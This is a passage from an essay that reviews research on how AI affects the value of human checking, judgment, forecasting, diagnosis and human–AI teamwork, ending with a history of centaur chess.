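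She can avoid this problem if she has something else to check against. A voter can look up a deadline on the county election office's website without knowing more than a chatbot, and a customer can see whether the flight the AI booked appears in the airline's records. Programmers can run the code. A computer checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is too long for anyone to read. These checks stay useful however good the AI becomes, because the checker doesn't have to be smarter than the AI.

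Outside checks require less expertise than Kaufman has in mind, and a machine can often carry them out. Her argument that workers must know their subject applies best where no such check exists, as with a legal strategy or a reading of ambiguous data. There, reviewers have only their own knowledge to rely on, so they become less valuable as AI overtakes them. Expertise in checking is therefore most valuable while AI is good enough to use but still worse than the expert at noticing its mistakes. Many professions are probably in that period now, but nobody can say how long it will last in each.

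Citations are often an unreliable check on AI answers. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a study, commissioned by the New York Times in early 2026, of the AI summaries above Google's search results. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the answers cited sources that didn't support what they said. Those answers could still be true, but readers who assume that a link backs the claim will often be wrong, so they have to open it. Doing so takes patience more than superior reasoning, so a person who does it can catch errors made by a much more capable system.

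### Does using AI weaken the skill?

If people stop practising critical thinking because AI does it for them, fewer people may be able to check AI's work competently in future. The best-known evidence for this comes from surveys, which can't show that AI is the cause.

Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 office and professional workers in 2025 and collected 936 examples of how they used AI at work. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking on the task, and people who had more confidence in themselves reported more. Workers also said their thinking had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing a task to supervising it. The survey measured how much effort people said they made, not how well they could think. Making less effort is sensible only when the AI is reliable at the task.

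Michael Gerlich, of SBS Swiss Business School, published a larger survey in the same year. Among 666 people in Britain, those who used AI tools more had lower scores for critical thinking, with a correlation of −0.68, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This would mean that AI use accounts for almost half the variation in scores. The correlation is very strong for a survey and should be treated with caution, because Gerlich relied heavily on people's descriptions of their own habits. People who see themselves as independent thinkers may report using AI less and questioning sources more. Younger people in the sample also used AI more and scored lower, so age may explain part of the correlation, and people who already dislike effortful thinking may be the most inclined to leave it to AI.

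Experiments avoid these problems by deciding at random who gets AI, and the most informative ones then take it away and test everyone. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or only their books and notes. Compared with the students who had only books and notes, those with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in a later exam without AI. Those who got hints scored 127% higher in practice and no worse in the exam.

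In another experiment, published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. This is the most worrying result for the argument about checkers, because developers need that skill to catch an AI's mistakes. But the AI group's results varied a great deal with how they used the assistant. Developers who asked it to explain concepts did well, while those who handed the coding over to it did badly.

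In experiments reported in April 2026, Grace Liu and colleagues gave some of about 1,200 people AI help with tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. When the AI was taken away after about ten minutes, these people did worse than those who had never had it, and gave up more often. An effect that appears within minutes is more likely to be a loss of effort than of ability, so it may disappear just as quickly.

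These experiments mostly concern people learning something new. The clearest evidence that experienced professionals lose a skill comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the change, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the months afterwards. The doctors weren't randomly assigned, and the drop could have other causes, since the clinics may have become busier or seen different patients. But the study looked at skilled people searching for something easily missed, which is more like checking an AI's work than a school exam is.

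There is also good evidence that AI can strengthen people's skills. Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard taught physics to 194 students, once in a well-run class and once at home with an AI tutor they had designed to make students work through each step. Tests straight after each lesson showed that students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The results for the Turkish students who got hints also show that the harm isn't inevitable. In both cases the designers made the AI withhold the answer, but most people don't use chatbots that way at work.

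The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the surveys. People who let AI do the thinking learn less from the task, while people who use it for explanations or hints may learn as much as they would without it, or more. None of these experiments measured critical thinking in general or followed workers for years, so we don't know how much of the loss would last or how much practice would restore it. Aviation has faced a similar problem. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that constant use of the autopilot could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often.

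## What is judgment, and which parts of it can AI do?

Bussewitz's list also includes judgment calls, which many people consider the safest human skill. Teigland (2026), in *AI's biggest paradox comes down to what AI can't do*, calls judgment "something that no algorithm can absorb". She is an executive at EY, a professional services firm whose clients pay for its staff's judgment.

In everyday speech, "judgment" covers at least four abilities: predicting what will happen, weighing options, choosing what to aim at and recognising good work. A visit to the doctor can involve all four. Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) divides a visit into data, prediction, judgment, action and outcome. The doctor orders tests, predicts what each treatment would do, and weighs the options in light of the patient's age and family. Economists call only the weighing "judgment".

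| Meaning of "judgment" | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| Predicting | Works out what is wrong and what each treatment would probably do |
| Valuing outcomes | Decides how bad a side effect would be for this patient, compared with the illness |
| Choosing aims | Settles with the patient whether to try for a cure or for comfort |
| Recognising quality ("taste") | Reads a trainee's treatment plan and can tell whether it is good |

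### Why cheaper prediction could make judgment more valuable

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) makes the best-known economic argument for the value of judgment. It treats recent AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. In the paper, prediction means using the information you have to fill in information you lack, such as the name of a person in a photograph. Judgment means working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. A decision needs both, so cheaper prediction should make judgment more valuable.

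Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment that might be fraudulent. Suppose refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 and letting a fraud through costs $180. If p is the chance of fraud, refusing costs 20 × (1 − p) on average and approving costs 180 × p. The two are equal when p = 20/(20 + 180), or 10%, so the bank should refuse any payment with more than a 10% chance of fraud.

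A better AI might estimate the chance of fraud at 1% for one payment and 60% for another when both had seemed 8% likely to be fraudulent. It doesn't change the $20 or $180 cost, and the bank can't tell whether a 12% chance is too risky until someone has set both costs.

The quality of the prediction affects how much the costs matter to the decision. Suppose 50 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent, and two managers disagree about what it costs to refuse an honest customer. One says $20, and the other says $180 because insulted customers cancel their cards. The higher figure would raise the threshold for refusing a payment to a 50% chance of fraud.

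| | No AI | AI flags 100 payments, 40 of them fraudulent | Better AI flags 60 payments, 48 of them fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of fraud | 5% for every payment | 40% for flagged payments | 80% for flagged payments |
| Best choice if refusing an honest customer costs $20 | Approve all | Refuse flagged payments | Refuse flagged payments |
| Best choice if it costs $180 | Approve all | Approve all | Refuse flagged payments |
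| Loss from assuming $20 when $180 is right | $0 | $3,600 | $0 |

Without AI, the managers' disagreement makes no difference. With the first AI, it matters a great deal. If the second manager is right, refusing the flagged payments costs $10,800 in lost customers and prevents only $7,200 of fraud. With the better AI, the managers agree again. In this example, judgment becomes more valuable when predictions are good enough to act on, then less valuable once they leave little doubt.

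Agrawal and colleagues also conclude that prediction and judgment are complements only if judgment is not too difficult. Suppose a safe option always pays 5, and a risky one pays 10 in half of all situations and less than 5 in the rest. Someone who has worked out which situations favour the risky option, and has an AI to predict which situation she is in, earns 7.5 on average. If working this out takes time and effort worth more than 2.5, she is better off taking the safe 5, and the AI's prediction doesn't help her. If judgment is easy, its value grows with the number of situations that AI can tell apart. With ten equally likely situations, judgment adds 1 to the average payoff when AI can recognise four of them, and 2 when it can recognise eight.

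The AI's percentages also have to be right. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a forecaster can be good at separating likely events from unlikely ones and still be overconfident. If the bank's AI gives an 8% chance of fraud to payments that are fraudulent 15% of the time, the bank will approve payments it should refuse, even though the bank has set the costs correctly.

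Gans (2026) argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that keeping the costs separate from the AI's probabilities makes them easier to change later, but that building them into the system is better when staff would apply the threshold badly. Either way, one person can set the costs for millions of payments, so human judgment can remain necessary even if very few jobs consist of it.

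### Does valuing have to stay human?

In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues assumed, but did not show, that only people can value outcomes. They reasoned that AI had no way to discover what people want beyond some rudimentary experiments.

But much of what looks like valuing is prediction. The cost of refusing an honest customer depends largely on how many refused customers leave and how much they would have spent. The bank can estimate both from its records, probably better with AI than by asking a manager. It must still decide how much weight to give a customer's embarrassment at the till, apart from the lost business, but that decision requires authority more than skill.

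AI systems can also learn preferences from examples, and developers have trained chatbots this way for years. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people rank a chatbot's alternative answers, then trained a second model to predict the rankings. This model predicted the choices of raters it had not learned from about 70% of the time, while raters agreed with one another about 73% to 77%.

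A model can learn one person's values too. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford had an AI interviewer talk to about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer a survey of social attitudes as that person would. The model's answers matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. Survey attitudes are easier to predict than hard choices with real consequences, but the result undermines the idea that AI can't infer what people want.

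Avi Goldfarb, one of the three Toronto economists, largely accepts this point. In the Justified Posteriors interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, he says that a model with enough data can in principle learn to predict judgment. He thinks it may fall short because there may never be enough data, people's tastes change, and nobody sees what would have happened if they had chosen differently. When an interviewer replies that people have the last problem too, Goldfarb agrees.

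Goldfarb also describes a manager at a large healthcare organisation who used to build AI tools and now chooses among them. Twenty or more people pitch to him each week, and he picks one or two. He knows which decisions his colleagues want to keep, and who has the power to block a change they dislike. Goldfarb thinks an AI could do this in principle, but not soon. The manager's advantage seems to come from information that nobody has written down, and an AI that worked in the organisation for a few years might acquire it.

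People's judgment can also be built into software. According to Agrawal and colleagues, automated cars are possible because someone can specify what a car should do in each situation it recognises. They expect machines to handle common cases, where the best action is known, and cases nobody can predict, where a standard default will do. That leaves people the cases in between. As AI learns to recognise more of these, people have more decisions to make, but each decision also gives someone a chance to study people's choices and program them.

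### What the economists changed in 2025

In a working paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) concluded that better prediction raises the returns to some kinds of judgment and lowers the returns to others. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of judgment. Payoff judgment is knowing which action to take in a given situation. Opportunity judgment is noticing that something could be started or improved, which is close to choosing aims.

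They find that opportunity judgment always complements tools such as computers. In their model, a worker has a probability g of spotting each further improvement, and each improvement is worth M after subtracting the effort. The process stops when she fails to spot one, so her expected total is g × M/(1 − g). Suppose M is 1. A worker with g = 0.5 produces 1 on average, and a colleague with g = 0.8 produces 4. If a tool doubles M, they produce 2 and 8, so the better judge gains four times as much from the tool.

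This result assumes that the tool does not change g. That assumption is reasonable for design software, but a chatbot can suggest improvements as well as carry them out. If it raised g to 0.9 for both workers, each would produce 18 and the second worker's advantage would disappear. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgment.

Payoff judgment complements AI only if accuracy still improves after people adjust their own effort. Take a doctor for whom treating a correctly diagnosed patient is worth 100 and treating a wrongly diagnosed one is worth −60. When 70% of her diagnoses are right, each treatment she knows how to choose is worth 52 on average. If AI raises her accuracy to 90%, each is worth 84, so her knowledge of treatments becomes more valuable. But AI also gives her a reason to put less effort into diagnosis. If her accuracy fell to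 60% as a result, each treatment would be worth only 36.

Their model also implies that AI may at first narrow the gap between workers, by replacing skill in carrying out tasks, and later widen it, as differences in judgment come to matter more. The widening is a prediction, and they don't claim to have observed it for AI.

### Taste and aims

Some of what people call taste is prediction. One of Goldfarb's interviewers suggested that people would handle a change of context better than AI, such as the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, when crowds carried umbrellas for reasons other than rain. Goldfarb said that a machine that got this wrong would be failing at prediction. The other interviewer doubted that a current model would make that mistake, because it could look up the weather forecast.

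The best test of AI's taste, in the narrower sense of recognising good work, is whether it agrees with experts. Lyu and colleagues found that AI ratings of creative ideas follow human ratings only loosely. AI does better on ordinary professional work. In 2025 OpenAI had experienced professionals from 44 occupations compare pairs of finished work products, such as legal briefs and engineering plans, without knowing whether a person or an AI had made them. An automated grader agreed with the professionals about 66% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another about 71% of the time.

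Experts disagree partly because they want different things. Furlong, in *Decoding and deploying legal judgment*, describes young lawyers who learn one partner's standards from a heavily marked-up draft, then find that the next partner's are different. An AI faces the same problem, though it could probably learn a particular partner's standards from enough marked-up drafts. It is less clear whether AI can recognise good work of an entirely new kind or an interesting research problem, and Chandra and colleagues thought it did badly at the latter.

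Many people believe that aims must come from human beings. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of a military system that correctly identifies an enemy soldier as a legitimate target but misses the moral reasons not to attack him. Wood and Rebera argue that people can respond to such reasons in ways that nobody can codify, and that if anybody could, developers would probably have built them in already. Experts made the same argument about driving in 2003, and it is no stronger now. Wood and Rebera's other argument, that only people can bear moral responsibility, doesn't depend on how capable the AI is.

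By contrast, *Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) argues that any testable version of the claim that AI can't show entrepreneurial judgment is already being proved false.

Goldfarb's own case for human aims is more modest. He says that as long as machines exist to serve people, they need people to tell them what people want. This is hard to deny, but everyone has wants, so having them is not a scarce skill that employers would pay extra for. The argument gives people a reason to keep control of AI, but it does little to show who will have jobs.

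### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments measure only prediction, because every forecast is scored against what happens. The best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, have an unusually good record on political and economic questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms.

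Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the superforecasters made them largely alone, although they do better in teams. Models may also copy the market prices they receive with the questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices.

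*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the copying problem in August and found that no entrant reliably beat the price it had received. This reflects poorly on the AI systems, but the superforecasters' median didn't reliably beat the price either.

A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the outdated human baseline, because professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots:

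| Tournament | Professionals' average lead per question, in points |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, so the best people may keep a small edge. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says they are now close to the best humans, though he has since started working with an AI forecasting company.

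Matching superforecasters shows impressive skill at prediction, but it doesn't test the ability to judge how much each outcome matters. Even if a homeowner knows that interest rates have a 95% chance of falling, whether she should fix her mortgage also depends on how badly she would cope if they rose.

### Diagnosis and treatment

Diagnosis is also prediction in the economists' sense, and AI now does it very well. The physician Andrew Parsons notes in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, 2026) that the Boston study of emergency patients also tested OpenAI's o1 on complex published cases, and that it got 78% of them right.

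Microsoft's MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors who ask questions and order tests step by step. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that in a peer-reviewed simulation it was more accurate than generalist doctors and chose tests with lower estimated costs. It diagnosed 83% of the complex cases, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). That was more than twice the doctors' accuracy, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. The comparison probably favors the AI, because the doctors could not look anything up in the test as Microsoft first described it in 2025. Choosing tests involves a trade-off, but the simulation counted their price and not the burden on patients.

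Parsons argues that doctors are still better than AI at what he calls management, which means deciding after a diagnosis what to treat, what to monitor and what to leave alone. He says management involves setting priorities, often without one right answer, whereas diagnosis puts a patient in a category.

The tests of management are less favourable to doctors than Parsons is. The Boston researchers also gave o1 five written cases about how to manage a patient. It scored more than 80% on an expert-written marking scheme, against a median of about 34% for doctors using ordinary reference sources. In a larger 2025 study, researchers at Stanford and Harvard tested 31 models on 100 real requests for specialist advice. The best models gave safer recommendations than generalist doctors, but some models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22% of cases, mostly because it left out something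 important.

These studies measured a mixture of prediction and valuing. Choosing a treatment requires both, but the marking schemes reward the choices a panel of specialists would make and take little account of the patient's own wishes. Doctors are not good at judging those wishes. In a 2012 British Medical Journal article, Albert Mulley and colleagues cited evidence that doctors believed 71% of patients with breast cancer considered keeping the breast a top priority, while only 7% of patients said so. Doctors do better when they ask patients what they want instead of guessing, and a chatbot can ask too.

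### Decisions in court

Computers were predicting legal decisions accurately before chatbots existed. In a contest to predict the outcomes of cases in the US Supreme Court's 2002 term, a simple statistical model got 75% right and a group of legal experts got 59%.

Bail decisions show the difference between prediction and valuing. When judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, the law requires them to predict whether the person will flee or commit a crime. In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to make this prediction using several hundred thousand New York cases. In their simulation, judges who followed it could have cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people with no rise in crime. The algorithm can't determine which option is better, because that depends on how much crime a city will accept to keep unconvicted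 people out of jail.

Some recent experiments come closer to testing valuing. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago had GPT-4o decide a simulated war-crimes appeal that American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges were swayed by a sympathetic defendant, and precedent had little effect on them. GPT-4o followed precedent and was little affected by sympathy for the defendant. In a follow-up on a different dispute, reported in early 2026, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with about half the time for judges.

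Posner and Saran's results show that AI can apply the law more consistently than judges. That makes the model much better at judging if judges should simply follow the rules. But if they should soften a rule that produces an unfair result, some of the judges' "errors" were good judgment, and the experiment provides no way to distinguish those from mistakes.

### The withdrawn study of a materials laboratory

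*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a November 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, seemed for a few months to have measured the value of judgment directly. It described an American company with more than 1,000 researchers that had introduced an AI tool for suggesting new materials. According to The Decoder, the paper mainly claimed that researchers with the tool produced 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and created 17% more product innovations.

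The paper also claimed that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little. It attributed the gap to judgment, since the best scientists could supposedly tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing and the others wasted time on bad ones. The Toronto economists' theory would predict this result. The European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress both cited the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

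MIT disowned the paper in May 2025 after a confidential review, saying in MIT Economics' *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the student had thanked in a footnote, said that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. The preprint server has since removed the paper. None of its figures, including those about judgment, should count as evidence.

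Without that paper, the claim that AI raises the value of judgment rests mostly on theory. The closest real experiment is probably one by Nicholas Otis and colleagues with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, some of whom received advice from a GPT-4 assistant. The assistant made no difference on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand improved their results by about 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Both groups received similar advice, so the difference probably came from which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out.

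This fits the theory, but the researchers sorted people by past business results, which also reflect money, location and luck. Experiments on other tasks often show the opposite. In the studies of creative work that Holzner and colleagues pooled, for example, laypeople gained most from AI, though those studies tested how well people produce ideas more than how well they choose among them. A direct test would first measure how well people pick out good suggestions, then give them an AI and check whether the better judges gain more.

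## When AI is better alone, does adding a person help?

By late 2026 AI matches or beats most people at producing ideas, analysing short arguments and forecasting. People who accept this often reply that a person working with AI will still beat AI alone. Amalia Kaufman's case for expertise assumes something similar, since paying an expert to check an AI's answers makes little sense unless the checking improves them. Researchers have tested the idea in well over a hundred experiments.

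### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two did better alone.

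The average conceals large differences between experiments:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better partner alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Person stronger than AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 |

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) lists classifying deepfakes and diagnosing medical cases as examples. In creation tasks, people produced something open-ended, such as a summary of social media posts. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks went better because they combine work that needs insight with routine work that AI can do, whereas in most decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision. But there were only 34 results for creation tasks, and their gain could be due to chance. The loss on decision tasks and the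 difference between the two kinds of task are both statistically significant.

Who was better to begin with mattered more. One research team kept the AI's accuracy and the screen the same across several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone suggests that whoever is better at a task is probably also better at knowing which partner to trust. A person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems, so when people were worse at the task, they usually still decided when to follow the AI.

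The comparison is slightly unfair to teams because the "better partner" is whoever scored higher in that experiment. When the two are about equally good, luck can raise the score the team has to beat. This bias is unlikely to explain a loss of 0.54. A bigger limitation is that the experiments mostly used older kinds of AI on tasks that researchers found convenient to study. They also left out tasks that neither partner could do alone.

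### Newer AI, feedback and conversation

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. For a while, that made it look as if better AI might solve the problem.

The October 2026 update to their work suggests otherwise. It covers only generative AI, which produces text or images, and shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis. Across 171 results from 54 experiments, the average loss against the better partner was 0.35. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight unusual experiments, the loss shrank to 0.20 but remained statistically clear. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only limited human checking. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to appear long after the experiment, so it is a weak guide to the models of late 2026.

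Another explanation is that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 gave participants the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice.

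| | Participants learned the right answers | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | +0.30 | −0.31 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss, perhaps because a plausible explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing. The gain of 0.30 is less certain because it rests on 24 results and could be zero. No study randomly assigned who got feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Even if Berger and colleagues are right, many jobs offer little feedback. A manager who follows an AI's advice to reject a job applicant never finds out how well the applicant would have done.

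The most encouraging result comes from letting people chat with the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. Alone, people got 55.5% right and GPT-4o got 71%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, which put them ahead of GPT-4o alone. Working with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got only 39% right by itself, raised their accuracy by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they can't simply have copied its answers.

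Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and explanation but could not reply. They gained only 21% to 38% of what they would have gained by always siding with whichever partner was right. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone.

Conversing with AI also seems to require a skill of its own. People who did best alone were not always those who did best with AI, and the correlation between the two abilities was at most about 0.64. People whose messages showed more awareness of what the chatbot knew and needed to be told benefited more from using it, though they were no better at answering alone. This is some of the best evidence for a specific skill that complements AI. The skill may become less important, though. The researchers also concluded that people adapted to the AI while it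 did little to adapt to them, and a chatbot that asked for missing information would reduce the need for the skill. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, also scored only 71%, which left plenty of room for improvement. Current models make few mistakes on questions like these, so a partner has much less to add.

Trials with doctors have been less encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, describes one in which a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 doctors, even though the model did very well by itself. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, tried a better procedure, in which the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently and the AI then wrote a comparison that set out where they disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, against 75% with ordinary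 reference sources. The AI alone scored 90%. The gap between the AI and the teams could be due to chance, but the trial provides no sign that adding a clinician improved on the AI.

### How a weaker partner can help

A worse forecaster can improve a better one's estimates. Suppose a person and an AI both estimate house prices, and neither is systematically too high or too low. Measured in tens of thousands of dollars, the person's typical error is 2 and the AI's is 1. The square of the typical error, called the variance, is 4 for the person and 1 for the AI.

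Now take a weighted average of the two estimates. Write w for the weight on the person and c for the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the average is

4w² + (1 − w)² + 4c × w(1 − w)

If the errors are unrelated, the last term disappears and the best weight on the person is one fifth. The variance is then 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8, which is 20% lower than the AI's. The person helps because her errors are sometimes in the opposite direction from the AI's and partly cancel them.

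The gain disappears quickly if the person and the AI make similar mistakes. The best weight on the person's estimate is (1 − 2c)/(5 − 4c), where c is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.25, the best weight is one eighth, and the variance falls only from 1 to 0.94. At 0.5, the best weight is zero. A less accurate partner is worth averaging in only if the correlation is lower than the better partner's typical error divided by the worse partner's, which is 1/2 here.

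The weight also has to be roughly right. With unrelated errors, the results are:

| Weight on the person | Variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (person alone) | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 2.05 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% (the best mix) | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0% (AI alone) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the person gets more than 40% of the weight, the team does worse than the AI alone.

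### Why people fall short of the best mix

People tend to give their own opinion too much weight. In experiments by Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer in the 1990s, people moved only about 20% to 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate. Someone who moves 30% of the way towards the AI keeps a weight of 70% on her own estimate. In the table, this reduces her error from 2 to 1.43, but the AI alone would have had an error of 1. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across their experiments. Giving too much weight to one's own opinion can't be the whole explanation, however, because people sometimes trust AI too much.

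People also seem to give an algorithm's prediction much the same weight every time. Maya Balakrishnan, Kris Ferreira and Jordan Tong had people predict demand for products with an algorithm's help, and sometimes gave them useful information that the algorithm lacked. People averaged their own prediction with the algorithm's in roughly constant proportions, so they followed it too closely when they had the extra information and not closely enough when they didn't. Telling people which information the algorithm had used reduced their errors.

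When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, they can't average their answers and have to choose one. In the hotel-review task, if their mistakes were unrelated, the AI would be right in about seven of every ten disagreements, so a participant should override it only when she has a special reason to think it is wrong. Always siding with the AI would give 73% accuracy. The participants got 69%, which means their overrides introduced four more mistakes than they corrected in every 100 reviews. For example, they might have overridden the AI 20 times, correcting 8 mistakes and creating 12.

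Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers collect independent judgments from people and AI and combine them with a statistical formula. When adding a person doesn't help, the problem is therefore mostly who decides how to combine the judgments. With a formula, the person still contributes an estimate but no longer has the last word, which is what many professionals care about most.

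### Chess teams

The belief that people with computers would beat computers alone owes much to chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year, Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could use a computer. According to a short history by a regular competitor who goes by Ozymandias online (2019), eight internet tournaments between 2005 and 2008 offered $132,000 in prizes to any combination of people and machines. Players called this freestyle chess, and called a team of a person and a computer a centaur.

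Two American amateurs with ordinary computers won the first of these tournaments, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. *AI in Chess* (2026) quotes the general lesson Kasparov drew: "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He wrote that it was also better than a strong player with a machine and a worse process. In his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, the economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for a labour market where people who work well with machines prosper. The health services company Optum (2014) called the centaur an "elegant example" of how people and machines should work together.

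The evidence from those years favoured the teams, but not by every measure. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a strong 2013 chess program to grade the moves from the 2005 to 2008 tournaments and from games between computers. Freestyle teams chose the program's preferred move more often than the computers did, and accounted for 85 of the top 100 performances on this measure. They did slightly worse than the computers when he measured how much their mistakes weakened their positions.

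The last large test before engines caught up took place in 2014. Nickel (2014), the tournament director, reported on it in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* after 18 of 29 rounds. Centaurs had beaten engines 24 times, lost 13 times and drawn 59 times, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5. That is a small advantage, about 40 points on the usual rating scale. Centaurs had also played with the white pieces, which move first, in 54 of the 96 games, and 20 of their 24 wins came with white. The most successful private engine, running on very powerful hardware, had four wins and four losses against the centaurs.

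Nickel's account of what people contributed is more specific than most claims about human strengths. Players prepared openings that led to promising positions, compared engines that disagreed, decided which lines to analyse more deeply, and exploited known weaknesses in an opponent's engine. They also lost time operating the machines and made mistakes that an engine would not. In one game, a player trusted engines that rated two moves as equal and chose the one that led to a draw. While he was thinking, his opponent's engine had already found that the other move would win.

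By 2017, centaurs no longer had an advantage over engines playing alone. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Ozymandias calculated the standings after about 20 rounds of another $20,000 tournament. Two entries listed as engines playing alone led with 11.5 points, and three centaurs were half a point behind. Entries were not always listed accurately, and about 89% of games ended in draws, so the result is closer to a tie than an engine victory. The tournament was the last sponsored event of its kind included in his history.

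Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think and may use any engine, preserved a human role for slightly longer. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how, before neural-network engines arrived, he beat strong opponents by researching moves that engines misjudged. He then won only two games in taking the world championship that ended in 2022, one of them because of an opponent's clerical error. Ten players shared the next world title, and Edwards reports that some strong events now end with every game drawn.

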